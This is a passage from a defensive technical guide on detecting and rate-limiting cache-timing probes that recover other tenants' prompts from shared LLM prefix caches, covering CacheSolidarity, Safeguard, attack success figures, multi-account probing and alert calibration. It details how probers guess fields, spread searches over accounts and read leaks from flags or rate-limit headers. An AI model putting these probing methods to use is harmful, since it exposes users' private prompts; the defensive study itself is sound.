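| 60 accounts hit it once each and its owner twice | 61 | 62 | 0.98 | 60 |

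With a threshold of 0.1, the low-RDR rule flags the single prober. It also flags the innocent batch customer, whose RDR is more than 100 times lower than the prober's. The 60 accounts pass easily. A high-RDR rule with a threshold of 0.8 flags the 60 accounts, as long as the block had a narrow history, but misses the single prober. An operator worried about both kinds of probing needs both rules.

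Mistaking the batch customer for a prober does no harm if the rule only demotes blocks to private, because the customer can still hit the private blocks it created. But if the rule sends an alert, somebody has to investigate it. The last column of the table is more useful for alerts, because only hits on another tenant's blocks can leak anything, and the batch customer has none. If another tenant had cached the template first, however, all 5,000 of the customer's requests would be cross-tenant hits, and the operator would have to check the request log to see whether the account was varying a sensitive field.

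The RDR also depends heavily on window length. If the prober's 60 hits arrive one per minute, the RDR over an hour is 0.03. In five-second windows, each hit is usually the only one, so the RDR is 1 and the low-RDR rule never triggers. Small counts cause a similar problem. One probe and the owner's two hits give an RDR of 2/3, the same as for two colleagues working on one document. It makes sense to keep counts for both a short and a long window, and to ignore the ratio until a block has a minimum number of hits.

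Chu and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold to the workload, because aggressive demotion can also remove popular prefixes from sharing. Those prefixes provide much of a shared cache's benefit, so a poorly tuned threshold could bring back part of the slowdown that full isolation causes.

### Why hit counters do not see failed guesses

A wrong guess doesn't match the target block, so it doesn't change that block's hit count. Any measure that uses only hits on the target, including the RDR, therefore detects a search mainly when it succeeds.

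In the travel example, suppose the cache matches single tokens and the first customer has asked about Orlando in August. The account searching for this request first tries 22 wrong cities. These requests don't hit the first customer's entry for Orlando and only add 22 hits to the application's common opening, which may receive thousands of hits in the same period. The 23rd city is Orlando, which produces one hit on the Orlando entry. The account then tries eight months in requests that also begin with Orlando, which adds eight hits to the Orlando entry and one to the entry for August.

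If the first customer sends nothing more, the Orlando entry has nine hits from one tenant and an RDR of 0.11. The August entry, which completes the search, has an RDR of 1. A low-RDR rule might flag the Orlando entry, but only because the search continued beyond it. The operator needs a count of misses and branches for each account, like the one described for the prefix tree, to detect the 22 failures.

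### CacheSolidarity flags the place where prompts part

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, adds two fields to each cache entry in vLLM. One identifies the user who created the entry and never changes, and the other is a flag. The method uses neither a ratio nor a classifier.

When a user hits an unflagged entry that belongs to someone else, the system allows the reuse and flags the entry. When a user reaches a flagged entry, the system checks who created the next entry on the prompt's path. If the same user created it, reuse continues. Otherwise, reuse stops at the flagged entry and the server recomputes the rest of the prompt.

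Pennas and colleagues explain this with three users whose prompts differ only in private details, such as a name. User 1 sends a prompt and creates entries 1 to 5. User 2's prompt starts the same way, so it hits entries 1 and 2 and then creates entries 6 to 8. The system flags entry 2, the last one the two prompts share. User 1 can still reuse entries 3 to 5, and User 2 can reuse entries 6 to 8. When User 3 sends the prompt with a different name, it hits entries 1 and 2 and the system has to recompute the rest, as it would even if User 3 had guessed User 1's name correctly.

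CacheSolidarity therefore responds to failed guesses, which Safeguard's counters don't detect. A wrong guess still hits the cached text before the guessed field, which sets a flag there and blocks access to other users' entries beyond it. A prober gets one guess at each branching point, or none if another user has already branched off there. Switching accounts doesn't help, because the flag is attached to the cached text and applies to everyone who doesn't own the next entry.

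The same rule also stops innocent reuse. If two customers ask the same question after a common template, the later customer may have to recompute it. An unrelated application that happens to share the first few blocks of a long template could also cause a flag near the template's start. Each later user would then have to compute the rest of the template once before having a copy to reuse.

In the paper's tests, which ran five artificial workloads on a 13-billion-parameter model, CacheSolidarity's performance stayed within 5 to 10% of full sharing on average. Compared with isolating every user, it achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency. Its checks took about 0.007 milliseconds per request, and the two fields added 32 bytes to each cache entry. Each workload had only ten users, so the results are limited evidence about services where thousands of customers' prompts branch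 off from the same templates.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Pennas and colleagues state their guarantee as a theorem. It compares two possible states of the cache that differ only in the text inside other users' entries. If an attacker's request produces the same sequence of hits and misses in both states, the attacker cannot learn from it which text is there. The theorem says that this holds except in two situations:

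- The request hits the first entry of a prompt. No earlier entry exists that could carry a flag, so a secret in the opening block remains exposed.
- The request hits an entry that nobody has flagged yet. This happens when a prober's first guess is correct and no other user has reused that entry before.

As written, the exception for the first entry is much wider than this explanation suggests. A prefix cache cannot hit a later entry after missing the first, so a request that misses the first entry misses all the others. The formal theorem therefore covers only requests with no hits, for which it is trivially true. It does not cover a prober who knows the application's template and hits its opening blocks every time. Support for CacheSolidarity has to come from how its flags work and from the experiments.

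To estimate how often the two exceptions would matter, the researchers hid the sensitive words in four public collections of prompts and had BERT, an older and fairly small language model, fill them in. Between 0.01% and 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first entry. BERT's first guess recovered between 1.51% and 5.03% of prompts, depending on the collection, with an average of 3.24%.

That average is for a stranger who relies on a general-purpose model. OptiLeak's results suggest that someone who knows the victim's field would guess better. The average also doesn't cover confirmation, where the prober tests only one value. If that value is right and the entry hasn't been flagged, CacheSolidarity serves the hit at full speed.

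In the researchers' comparison, CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of prompts with sensitive content, and their version of SafeKV protected 96.95%. The two systems failed on different prompts. SafeKV's classifier missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which CacheSolidarity protected because it ignores meaning. CacheSolidarity failed when the secret was easy to guess or came at the very beginning of the prompt.

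### Switching protection off under load

Heavy load makes cache hits and misses harder to tell apart, so CacheSolidarity's Activator component can turn protection off on a busy server to avoid unnecessary recomputation.

The operator first measures the response times of hits and misses at various request rates and prompt lengths. For each combination, the Activator stores how much the two distributions overlap. If $f_{\text{hit}}$ and $f_{\text{miss}}$ are their probability densities, the overlap is

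$$O = \int \min\big(f_{\text{hit}}(t),\, f_{\text{miss}}(t)\big)\,dt.$$

The overlap is 0 if timing separates cache hits from misses perfectly and 1 if the two timing distributions are identical. While the server runs, the Activator looks up the overlap for the recent request rate and average prompt length. If the overlap is above a threshold $\theta$, the Activator allows full sharing. If it is below the threshold, or if nobody has measured that combination of rate and length, the Activator keeps protection on. The system keeps setting flags in either case, so they are ready when protection returns.

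The overlap has a simple meaning for an attacker. If a hit and a miss are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess from one response time is right with probability $1 - O/2$. This makes it possible to translate the thresholds that Pennas and colleagues recommend:

| Type of application | Recommended $\theta$ | How often one timing can be right while protection is off |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, legal or confidential | 80–100% | Less than 60% at $\theta$ = 80%; at 100%, protection stays on |
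| General-purpose | 50–70% | Less than 75% at 50%, less than 65% at 70% |
| Latency-sensitive | 20–40% | Less than 90% at 20%, less than 80% at 40% |

The thresholds for latency-sensitive applications are very permissive. At 20%, the Activator can turn protection off even though an attacker may still guess correctly from a single measurement almost nine times in ten. In a ten-minute test on a 13-billion-parameter model, attacks stopped succeeding only once the threshold reached about 60%. That result depends on how well the test's attacker used the response times.

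Abu Bakar (September 2026) examined the effect of load more closely in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*. Most of the paper's seven experiments used a vLLM server that was also handling real users' requests. The main measure was the difference between the average times for hits and misses, divided by the spread of the times. It was 0.78 with only the normal traffic and fell to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests in the background. Using four or eight such programs made no further detectable difference.

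The signal became weak but did not disappear. In another experiment, the AUC was 0.650 with normal traffic and fell to 0.531 when extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time. When they overlapped with nearly all of it, the AUC rose to 0.574. The conditions ranked in the same order in a later run that alternated between them, so changes in traffic over the day probably don't explain why the signal was weakest at the intermediate load.

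One possible explanation is that constant heavy traffic makes a server consistently slow, while intermittent traffic delays only some requests. The data fit this explanation, since variation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted the strength of the signal better than the amount of overlap did. But Abu Bakar could not observe the server's scheduler directly, and the correlation does not establish the cause.

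Abu Bakar also calculated how much a simple attacker would gain by combining measurements. With normal traffic, a single pair of timings was correct 69.5% of the time, and a majority vote over nine pairs would be correct 89.5% of the time. Nine pairs would raise the success rate from only 52.5% to 56.2% where a single pair was least accurate, and from 58.4% to 69.9% at the heaviest load. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and that the attacker can get a fresh comparison each time, which cache pollution makes difficult in practice.

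The main effect also appeared with vLLM running on two GPUs, where the standardized difference fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Two tests with SGLang were inconclusive, partly because SGLang shared its GPU with the production vLLM server and there was no quiet period for comparison. All the experiments used one type of GPU and one model family, so the numbers may not apply to other systems.

These results make the Activator's method look risky. It estimates the overlap from the average request rate and prompt length, but steady and irregular traffic can have the same averages, and the signal may be much clearer in one than in the other. A prober's own requests also count towards the load. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that someone could try to influence the switch this way, and they use a sliding window and a fixed threshold to make it harder.

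The Activator also accounts only for the response time of the request that hits the cache. It ignores the requests queued behind it, which a hit also speeds up. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao used those queued requests to detect a cached text of 256 tokens or more almost every time, with the server at up to half its capacity. Setting the threshold to 100% seems safer for operators who use CacheSolidarity, though it requires extra recomputation. Abu Bakar likewise advises against treating load as a defence and recommends isolation, or a policy that prevents tenants who don't trust each other from detecting cross-tenant hits.

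### The protective flags can leak too

In November 2026, Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with its protection always on. They scored an attack by its advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't.

They could detect the first cross-tenant hit with an advantage of about 0.98, as expected from the exception for unflagged entries. They also found that the flags themselves leak information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. A flag's position depends on what other users have sent and determines how much of a later request can hit the cache. A prober can therefore learn about someone else's prompt from the protection's effect on cache hits.

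This does not contradict the theorem by Pennas and colleagues, because the theorem only compares cache states with the same owners and flags. It does not cover cases where the victim's request changes the flags.

Sun and Xiao also found that the public code leaves the old flag in place when vLLM reuses a piece of memory for new text. The old flag can then block sharing of text that nobody has probed, which gradually destroys much of the benefit of the cache. It would also cause false alarms in a monitor that treats flags as signs of suspicious use. They fixed this fault before measuring the leak from the flags. They could not test the Activator because it was missing from the public code.

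The problem is likely to affect other systems that change the cache in response to what tenants do. For example, when Safeguard demotes a block, tenants who used to hit it start to miss, which could tell them something about how others have been using it. Sun and Xiao did not measure this for SafeKV, but they did find that neither narrowing what tenants share nor reacting after a suspicious request guarantees that someone can't find out whether a particular text is in the cache.

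An operator can avoid this new leak by using these records only for logging and alerts. The monitor can note each block's creator and count cross-tenant hits without changing how the cache responds, so the boundaries between tenants can stay fixed. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, chosen by the part of the system that knows each user's group. If those salts work, the records should contain no hits between groups, and even one is a reason to check the configuration.

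## Setting rate limits and working out what they slow down

Request logs and cache records show probing only after it has begun. A rate limit caps how many guesses anyone can make before the operator detects the probing, and the operator can set one without knowing which accounts are responsible. The limit helps only if the prober needs more guesses than it allows before the target prompt leaves the cache.

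### How a token bucket works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits to send a request, not pieces of text. Each account has a bucket that holds up to $b$ permits and refills at a steady rate $r$. Every request uses up one permit, and the server refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In any period of length $t$, an account can therefore send at most

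$$N(t) = b + rt$$

requests. The rate sets the long-run average and the bucket size sets the largest burst. At 60 requests a minute with a bucket of 60, an account that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and 360 in its first five minutes. With a bucket of one, it has to wait a second between requests and can send 301.

The bucket refills continuously. A simpler limiter that resets its count every minute would let a client send 60 requests just before the reset and another 60 just after it.

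A small bucket is most useful against measurements that need many nearly simultaneous requests. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao needed 51 requests in under a tenth of a second to detect a 1,024-token text on a server at half load. They calculate that, if the provider enforces its limit second by second, an attacker needs an allowance of about 3,000 requests a minute, or a few accounts, to send that burst.

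Spacing out the requests of all accounts together weakens this measurement but doesn't stop it. With five milliseconds between requests, Sun and Xiao's advantage fell to between 0.56 and 0.66 for a text of that length. On an idle server, it was 1.00 even with requests up to 30 milliseconds apart.

### What the limit should count

Most published limits count requests or text tokens, but an operator can count other things too.

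| What the limit counts | Probing it slows | Honest users it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Any search that needs many guesses | Agents, autocomplete, batches of short prompts |
| Input tokens | Cache flushing, lists of long documents | People who work with long documents |
| Accounts per person or company | Searches split among many accounts | Companies that keep projects in separate accounts |
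| Requests from a group of linked accounts | Searches split among accounts the operator has linked | Strangers who share an office network or a reseller |
| Distinct values in one template field | Searches through names, dates or account numbers | Extraction jobs that run one template over many records |

Input tokens are a poor measure of guessing because guesses can be short. A limit of 50,000 input tokens a minute allows 833 guesses of 60 tokens each. The same limit does slow cache flushing. Zheng and colleagues' test server could hold about 250,000 tokens of cached text, so one account would need about five minutes to replace it all.

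The best way to limit probing is to cap the number of distinct values tried in a field. Because of cache pollution, a prober learns nothing new by repeating a value, so the limit doesn't need to count repeats. Retries and health checks then don't count toward the limit, and a traveller who compares five months uses five values. The field counter described earlier for finding single-field changes already counts distinct values.

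Extraction jobs are the main problem, because a company with 10,000 invoices would reach any useful limit within minutes. The operator can give such a customer its own cache salt, which makes the limit unnecessary. The server could also switch an account to a private salt automatically when it reaches the limit, so that the customer gets slower replies instead of errors.

A limit on distinct values doesn't cover probes that share no template, such as a list of unrelated documents or a set of paraphrases. For those probes, the operator still needs a looser limit on requests and input tokens.

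A rate limit should depend only on what the account has sent. Limiting cross-tenant hits would target the only requests that leak anything, but Sun and Xiao point out that refusing a request because it would hit reveals the hit. A limit on misses has the same flaw, because a prober could work out which guesses had counted from when the refusals began.

### Sizing a limit against the cache lifetime

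Rate limits are usually quoted per minute, but what matters for a prober is how many requests they can send while the text stays cached. Song and colleagues report an average of about 111 requests per recovered token, which later papers, including the one by Chu and colleagues, give as 112.72. The calculations here round 112.72 up to 113.

At 60 requests a minute, ignoring any initial burst, one account can send 300 requests in the five minutes before a cache entry expires, enough to recover 2.7 tokens. Twenty accounts can send 6,000 requests and recover about 53 tokens, enough for a couple of sentences. Trying all 10,000 possible values of a field would take one account 167 minutes and 20 accounts about eight minutes, so the 20 accounts would get through 60% of the values before the entry expired.

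A longer lifetime has the same effect as a higher limit:

| Cache lifetime | Requests from one account at 60 a minute | Tokens recovered at 113 requests each | Share of a 10,000-value field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 32 | 36% |
| 12 hours | 43,200 | 382 | All of it |
| 24 hours | 86,400 | 765 | All of it |

An operator who extends cache retention from five minutes to 12 hours without changing the rate limit gives every account 144 times as many guesses before a cached prompt expires.

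The token column assumes an average prober without special knowledge. OptiLeak reached 19 requests per token on financial prompts, and at that rate 300 requests would recover 15 tokens instead of fewer than three.

The operator can also start from an acceptable risk and work back to the limit. Suppose a field has $V$ equally likely values, the text stays cached for a time $T$, and the prober has $m$ accounts. To keep the chance of finding the value at or below $p$, the limit has to satisfy

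$$m\,(b + rT) \le pV.$$

If a field has 10,000 possible values, a prober has 20 accounts and the acceptable chance of success is 5%, the accounts can make 500 guesses in total per lifetime, or 25 each. With a five-minute lifetime, a bucket of five that refills at four a minute allows exactly 25. If some values are much more common than others, a prober will try those first, and the real chance will be higher than 5%.

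Limiting all requests to 25 in five minutes would make a coding agent unusable, but few customers of a bank's assistant would notice a limit of 25 different account numbers in that time. With a 12-hour cache lifetime, the same calculation allows 25 account numbers per half-day. That is still plenty for most customers, but not for the bank's own accounts department, which would need a separate salt.

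The lifetime in the formula is often longer than the one the provider documents. Zheng and colleagues note that OpenAI's cache at the time kept text for five to ten minutes after its last use, and for up to an hour at quiet times. Each hit on such a cache restarts the countdown. A customer who chats for half an hour therefore keeps the opening of the conversation in a five-minute cache for 35 minutes, long enough for one account at 60 requests a minute to make 2,100 guesses.

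A guess renews the target block only if it is correct, because a wrong guess misses the block. Once a prober has found the first field of a form, each attempt at the second field renews the first field's block, while the blocks that hold the later fields continue to age. vLLM has no fixed block lifetime, so the operator can use a high percentile of the measured block ages instead.

Rate limits work best against very large searches. An unknown eight-digit account number has $10^8$ possible values. One account sending 60 requests a minute would need more than three years to try them all. Twenty accounts would need 58 days, which is still far longer than any of the cache lifetimes in the table.

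Rate limits don't prevent confirmation, because it takes only one request, which any usable limit allows. Someone with a list of 300 names could check them all from one account in five minutes. A strict limit on distinct values reduces how many names the prober can check, but they can still start with the ones that matter most.

### How a published attack fared under limits

Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on the six-field medical form, comparing four ways of choosing guesses with and without practical limits. The limits were 5,000 requests a minute (taken from one of OpenAI's customer tiers), five minutes in total, and 250,000 tokens of cache space. Each cell below gives the success rate without limits, then the rate with them.

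| How the attack chose its guesses | Disease | Symptoms | Whole form |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from values seen in similar data | 60% → 45.5% | 23.5% → 9% | 22% → 8% |
| With a simple statistical classifier | 59% → 54% | 27.5% → 13.5% | 26.5% → 12.5% |
| By the probability of individual words | 67.5% → 62% | 53.75% → 12.5% | 49% → 9.5% |
| With a fine-tuned language model | 54% → 0% | 18% → 0% | 10% → 0% |

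Other papers usually repeat two figures, 62% for diseases and 13.5% for symptoms, but no single method achieved both. Addagada, for example, gives them side by side without mentioning that they come from different methods. The best rate for a whole form was 12.5%.

The limits protected the harder fields much more than the easier ones. With the word-probability method, they cut success on symptoms by more than three-quarters but success on diseases by less than a tenth. A limit that prevents full reconstruction may therefore not protect a field with relatively few likely values, such as the disease, which may be the most sensitive item in this form.

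The request limit almost certainly had no effect on these results. Judging by their average attempts and running times, the three methods that still worked sent about 240 to 390 requests a minute, less than a tenth of what the limit allowed. They also used less than a quarter of the cache space on average. So the five-minute limit was the restriction that mattered, though the test may not have applied it strictly, since the word-probability method ran for 348 seconds on average.

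The experiment therefore supports short cache lifetimes more than rate limits. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have been tight enough to slow the attack. The statistical classifier needed 1,086 attempts on average, which would have taken 18 minutes from one account. An attacker with four accounts could have regained the original speed.

### What providers publish

Large providers set their rate limits mainly to manage capacity, and the limits are far too high to stop a field search. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organization can send between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute to the company's newest models, depending on its standard usage tier. At 4,000 a minute, trying 10,000 values takes two and a half minutes. Anthropic's own service isn't vulnerable to this because it doesn't share caches between organizations, but an operator who used the same limits on a server with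 a shared cache would be.

Anthropic uses a token bucket and warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* gives the same example. Neither company promises to enforce every limit this way, so you can't tell from the published per-minute limit how large a burst the service will accept.

Both companies also restrict how fast traffic can grow. Each minute, Anthropic allows an organization's use of a model to rise a fixed amount above its recent peak. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. These rules catch sudden surges, such as a large attempt to flush the cache, but a slow series of guesses stays well below these limits.

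Some details of these schemes would be risky on a shared cache. For example, Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards its standard input-token limits. Suppose an account sends near-duplicate guesses with a long common opening, each 2,000 tokens long with all but 20 read from the cache, under a limit of two million input tokens a minute. If the limit counts every token, the account can send 1,000 guesses a minute. If it counts only uncached tokens, it allows 100,000, so only the separate request limit still restricts the account.

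An allowance that counts only uncached tokens can also reveal cache hits. Anthropic reports the remaining input-token allowance in the headers of each reply, rounded to the nearest thousand. If tenants shared the cache, the allowance would shrink less after a long cross-tenant hit, and a prober could detect the hit from the header without timing anything. An operator with a shared cache should count every input token in full against the allowance, whether or not it was cached.

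A cache operator should count each request towards the rate limit when it arrives, because a prober may disconnect after the first token. OpenAI similarly counts unsuccessful requests towards its per-minute limits. The operator also has to check the limit before looking up the prompt in the cache, so that a refused request neither stores text nor renews an entry.

Batch interfaces often have their own limits. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, and OpenAI's batch jobs don't count toward the limits on ordinary requests. A prober can learn little from response times in a batch, but could detect cache hits from a usage report that lists cached tokens for each request. If batch jobs from different tenants share a cache, the limit on distinct values should cover those jobs too.

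OpenAI sets its rate limits per organization and project, not per user, so an application with thousands of users behind one account has to limit them itself. OpenAI recommends capping each user's usage per day, week or month, with a hard stop or manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap. For cache probing, a daily cap suits entries that last a day but is too coarse for entries that last five minutes.

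### Spreading guesses over many accounts

A prober can multiply any per-account limit by using more accounts, so Sun and Xiao define an attacker's budget as the sum of the limits on all the accounts the attacker controls. Chu and colleagues likewise assume that an adversary can open and coordinate any number of accounts.

The best-documented case of such coordination involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

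That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. An account limited to 60 requests a minute could send that many in 11 minutes, so an ordinary per-account limit would not have been the main obstacle. A cache prober with 20,000 accounts could test every value in a field of 10,000 twice by sending one request from each account. Few probers are likely to have that many accounts, but the twenty assumed in the earlier examples is a modest number.

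Accounts can be cheap. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) examines a tool that creates free accounts in bulk and pools them behind a single proxy to get around per-account limits. One seller in a channel where such accounts circulate offered access to Claude at six cents on the dollar.

Operators can respond by restricting new accounts more than established ones. Anthropic may start new organizations below its standard limits and raise those limits as the account builds up a history, partly to prevent fraud. OpenAI raises an organization's tier as its total credit purchases grow. On a shared cache, the safest version is to give each new or free account its own salt until it qualifies for the common cache. Honest new users then wait a little longer for their first tokens, but a prober gains nothing by opening more accounts.

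In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillation campaigns by around 90 to 99%. That is a large success against distillation, because a model needs a great deal of data to learn from. The same reduction would help much less against cache probing, where one request in a hundred may confirm a name.

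### Linking accounts

To apply one limit to several accounts, the operator has to recognize that they belong together. Anthropic's February report lists several signs the company used: shared payment methods, related network addresses, matching request metadata, and synchronized traffic with identical patterns. It also describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

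A shared payment card is the clearest of these signs, though free accounts have no card. Applying one limit to all accounts on a card also does little harm when the link is innocent, since a company that pays for five projects can reasonably share one allowance among them.

Network addresses are weaker evidence, because everyone in an office or university may share one, while a prober can rent a different one for every account. If the operator pooled accounts by address alone, a few busy students could use up a whole campus's allowance.

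A shared template doesn't link accounts either, because every customer of an application uses its template. The way the accounts divide up the values can be more informative. Take the eight accounts that each asked the travel assistant about one month for the same trip. If eight unrelated customers picked among twelve months at random, the probability that all eight would choose different ones is

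$$\frac{12 \times 11 \times 10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5}{12^8} \approx 0.046.$$

Honest customers choose some months more often than others, which makes eight different choices even less likely. Accounts that share out a search have no reason to try a value twice, so a lack of repeats is suspicious. This test works only for fields in which honest customers often choose the same values. It doesn't work for account numbers, because each bank customer normally asks about a different account.

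The operator should also compare the overlap in accounts' active times with what chance would produce. Suppose two accounts are each active in 72 minutes of a day. If those minutes fell at random over 24 hours, the expected overlap would be between three and four minutes. If both accounts belong to people who work the same eight hours, it rises to about 11 minutes, so the operator should compare accounts with others that keep similar hours. Even then, an overlap of 50 minutes would be hard to explain as coincidence. Accounts that take turns have almost no active minutes in common, and one starts as another stops.

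Each sign has innocent explanations, so it makes sense to require two before pooling accounts, and to pool only the allowance for distinct values in a sensitive field. Colleagues linked by mistake can then use the service normally for everything else.

The pool should add up each account's count of distinct values. If it counted distinct values across the whole group instead, a value that another member had already tried would leave the remaining allowance unchanged. A prober could then use the rate limiter to learn about the requests of anyone wrongly grouped with them, even if the cache revealed nothing.

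## Choosing alert thresholds, testing them and responding

Rate limits cap how much a prober can learn, but the operator still has to decide when a pattern in the logs justifies an alert. Probers are probably rare, so even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent accounts than actual probers.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts and ten of them are probing the cache. A detector that catches 90% of probers and has a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine probers and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine. If the false-positive rate were 0.01% instead, it would flag the same nine probers and about ten innocent accounts, so nearly half the alerts would be genuine.

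Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this effect with Bayes' theorem. If $I$ is an intrusion and $A$ is an alarm, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}.$$

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and flags one innocent event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. If it flags one innocent event in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even if it catches every intrusion.

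A more sensitive detector can therefore be less useful. Liu and colleagues compared methods for spotting model extraction. Among windows with 5% attack queries, their own method flagged 59.0% and Mahalanobis distance flagged 70.5%. But Mahalanobis distance also flagged 14.2% of innocent windows, compared with 0.3% for their method. If those rates applied to the service with ten probers, Mahalanobis distance would flag seven of them and 14,200 innocent accounts, while Liu and colleagues' method would flag six and 300.

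People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills led him to expect that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. By that standard, even the detector with a 0.01% false-positive rate is barely good enough. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

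A false-positive rate also needs a unit. A rate of 0.01% per account per day gives ten false alerts a day on this service. If the monitor checks every account every five minutes and the same rate applies to each check, there are 2,880 false alerts a day. Starting from the number of alerts staff can investigate is easier. If they can handle five false alerts a day, all the monitor's rules together can flag at most 0.005% of innocent accounts per day.

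### Calibrating on ordinary traffic

The operator can set a threshold by running the monitor over past logs and finding the score that only the allowed share of accounts exceeds. The operator can then check whether the false-positive rate holds on later logs that were not used to choose the threshold.

Confirming a very low false-alert rate takes a lot of data. If the monitor raises no false alerts in $n$ independent account-days (one account observed for one day), the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 account-days without a false alert. A service with 300 accounts would need 100 days, and in practice longer, because an account tends to behave similarly from day to day.

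Old logs may already contain probing, so operators should examine the highest-scoring accounts before treating the logs as free of it. When Liu and colleagues mixed 1% attack queries into their reference traffic, detection of windows with 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%, but the false-positive rate stayed at 1.1%. An operator who watched only the false alerts would not notice the drop in detection.

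Public traces can help an operator who has few logs, though each has important gaps. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) provides a year of records from a commercial service, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The records include anonymous user identifiers, times, prompt and reply lengths, and cached-token counts, so they suit rules about volume and short replies. They don't suit rules about near-duplicates because they contain no prompt text or block hashes.

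*Mooncake* (2024) provides a one-hour trace of 23,608 requests, with hashes of 512-token blocks that let an operator replay cache hits. Blocks of that size can hide shared openings shorter than one block, as *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) notes of another trace. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) published a sample of Alibaba's traffic with finer hashes, but according to Nixon and colleagues the sample covers two hours and omits user identifiers. None of these traces seems to include both account identifiers and block hashes, so operators need their own logs to measure how often innocent accounts hit other tenants' text. *ServeGen* (2025) can simulate honest load by generating artificial traffic based on billions of production requests.

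Different types of customer need different thresholds. In the Alibaba traces, Wang and colleagues found that 47% of text requests from chat users continued an earlier conversation, compared with 0.08% of requests from business customers' programs. Those programs often send the same instructions more than ten times a second with different data attached, so a near-duplicate threshold based on chat users would flag many of them. Resellers need their own group because one account may carry the traffic of thousands of people. If a group is too small to calibrate, giving each member a separate cache salt may be easier than finding a threshold.

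Wang and colleagues also found that users very rarely hit each other's cached text, apparently because they write their own instructions. On a service like that, a cross-tenant hit is a strong sign of probing. It is a much weaker sign in an application that puts the same template before every request, unless the monitor counts only hits on text after the template.

Thresholds also go out of date. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, prompts became longer and replies shorter. A rule that flags accounts for short replies would have caught more and more innocent ones, even if probing had not changed. The operator can recalibrate thresholds every month and after any change to a model or template, but somebody should check large shifts before accepting them as normal.

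### Combining signals and accumulating evidence

Requiring two signals before alerting can cut false alerts sharply. If two rules each flag 1% of innocent accounts, and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of innocent accounts trigger both. However, this also misses more probers. If each rule independently catches 90% of probers, only 81% trigger both.

However, the errors are often related. For example, a document-classification job can produce both near-duplicates and one-token replies. If 30% of the innocent accounts flagged by one rule also trigger the other, the combined false-positive rate is 0.3%, which means 300 false alerts instead of ten. The operator should measure the combined rate on real logs and combine signals that have different innocent causes, such as near-duplicates and searches that stop at a cross-tenant hit.

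Signals can also accumulate over time, an extension that Liu and colleagues suggest for their detector. A standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps one score per account and updates it with each new observation $x_n$:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P(x_n \mid \text{prober})}{P(x_n \mid \text{innocent})}\right).$$

An observation raises the score if a prober is more likely than an innocent customer to produce it, and lowers the score if the reverse is true. The monitor sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

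In an invented example, each series of near-duplicates counts as one observation, and 2% of innocent series and 50% of probers' series end at their only cross-tenant hit. A series that ends this way adds $\ln(0.50/0.02) = 3.2$ to the score, and any other series subtracts 0.7. With a threshold of 9.2, three suspicious endings in a row cause an alert, but two do not. A prober would complete about eight series on average before the alert.

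If the series are independent, an innocent account completes an average of at least $e^h$ (here 10,000) of them between false alerts. If 100,000 accounts each produce one series a day, the operator would get at most about ten false alerts a day. In practice, a few customers whose normal work resembles probing would cause most of these alerts, which is another reason to estimate the probabilities separately for each customer type.

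The score cannot fall below zero, so a prober can't use months of ordinary requests to offset later probing. It is a single number with no prompt text in it, so the monitor can keep it after deleting its hashes at two days and still detect someone who completes one search a week.

### Testing with planted prompts

The operator can test the monitor by planting dummy prompts and simulating a search for them. One test account sends prompts containing invented values, such as account numbers the bank will never issue, and another probes the cache for those values. The two accounts share a cache salt that no other account has, so they can get cache hits on each other's prompts, as two customers on a shared cache would, but not on any real customer's.

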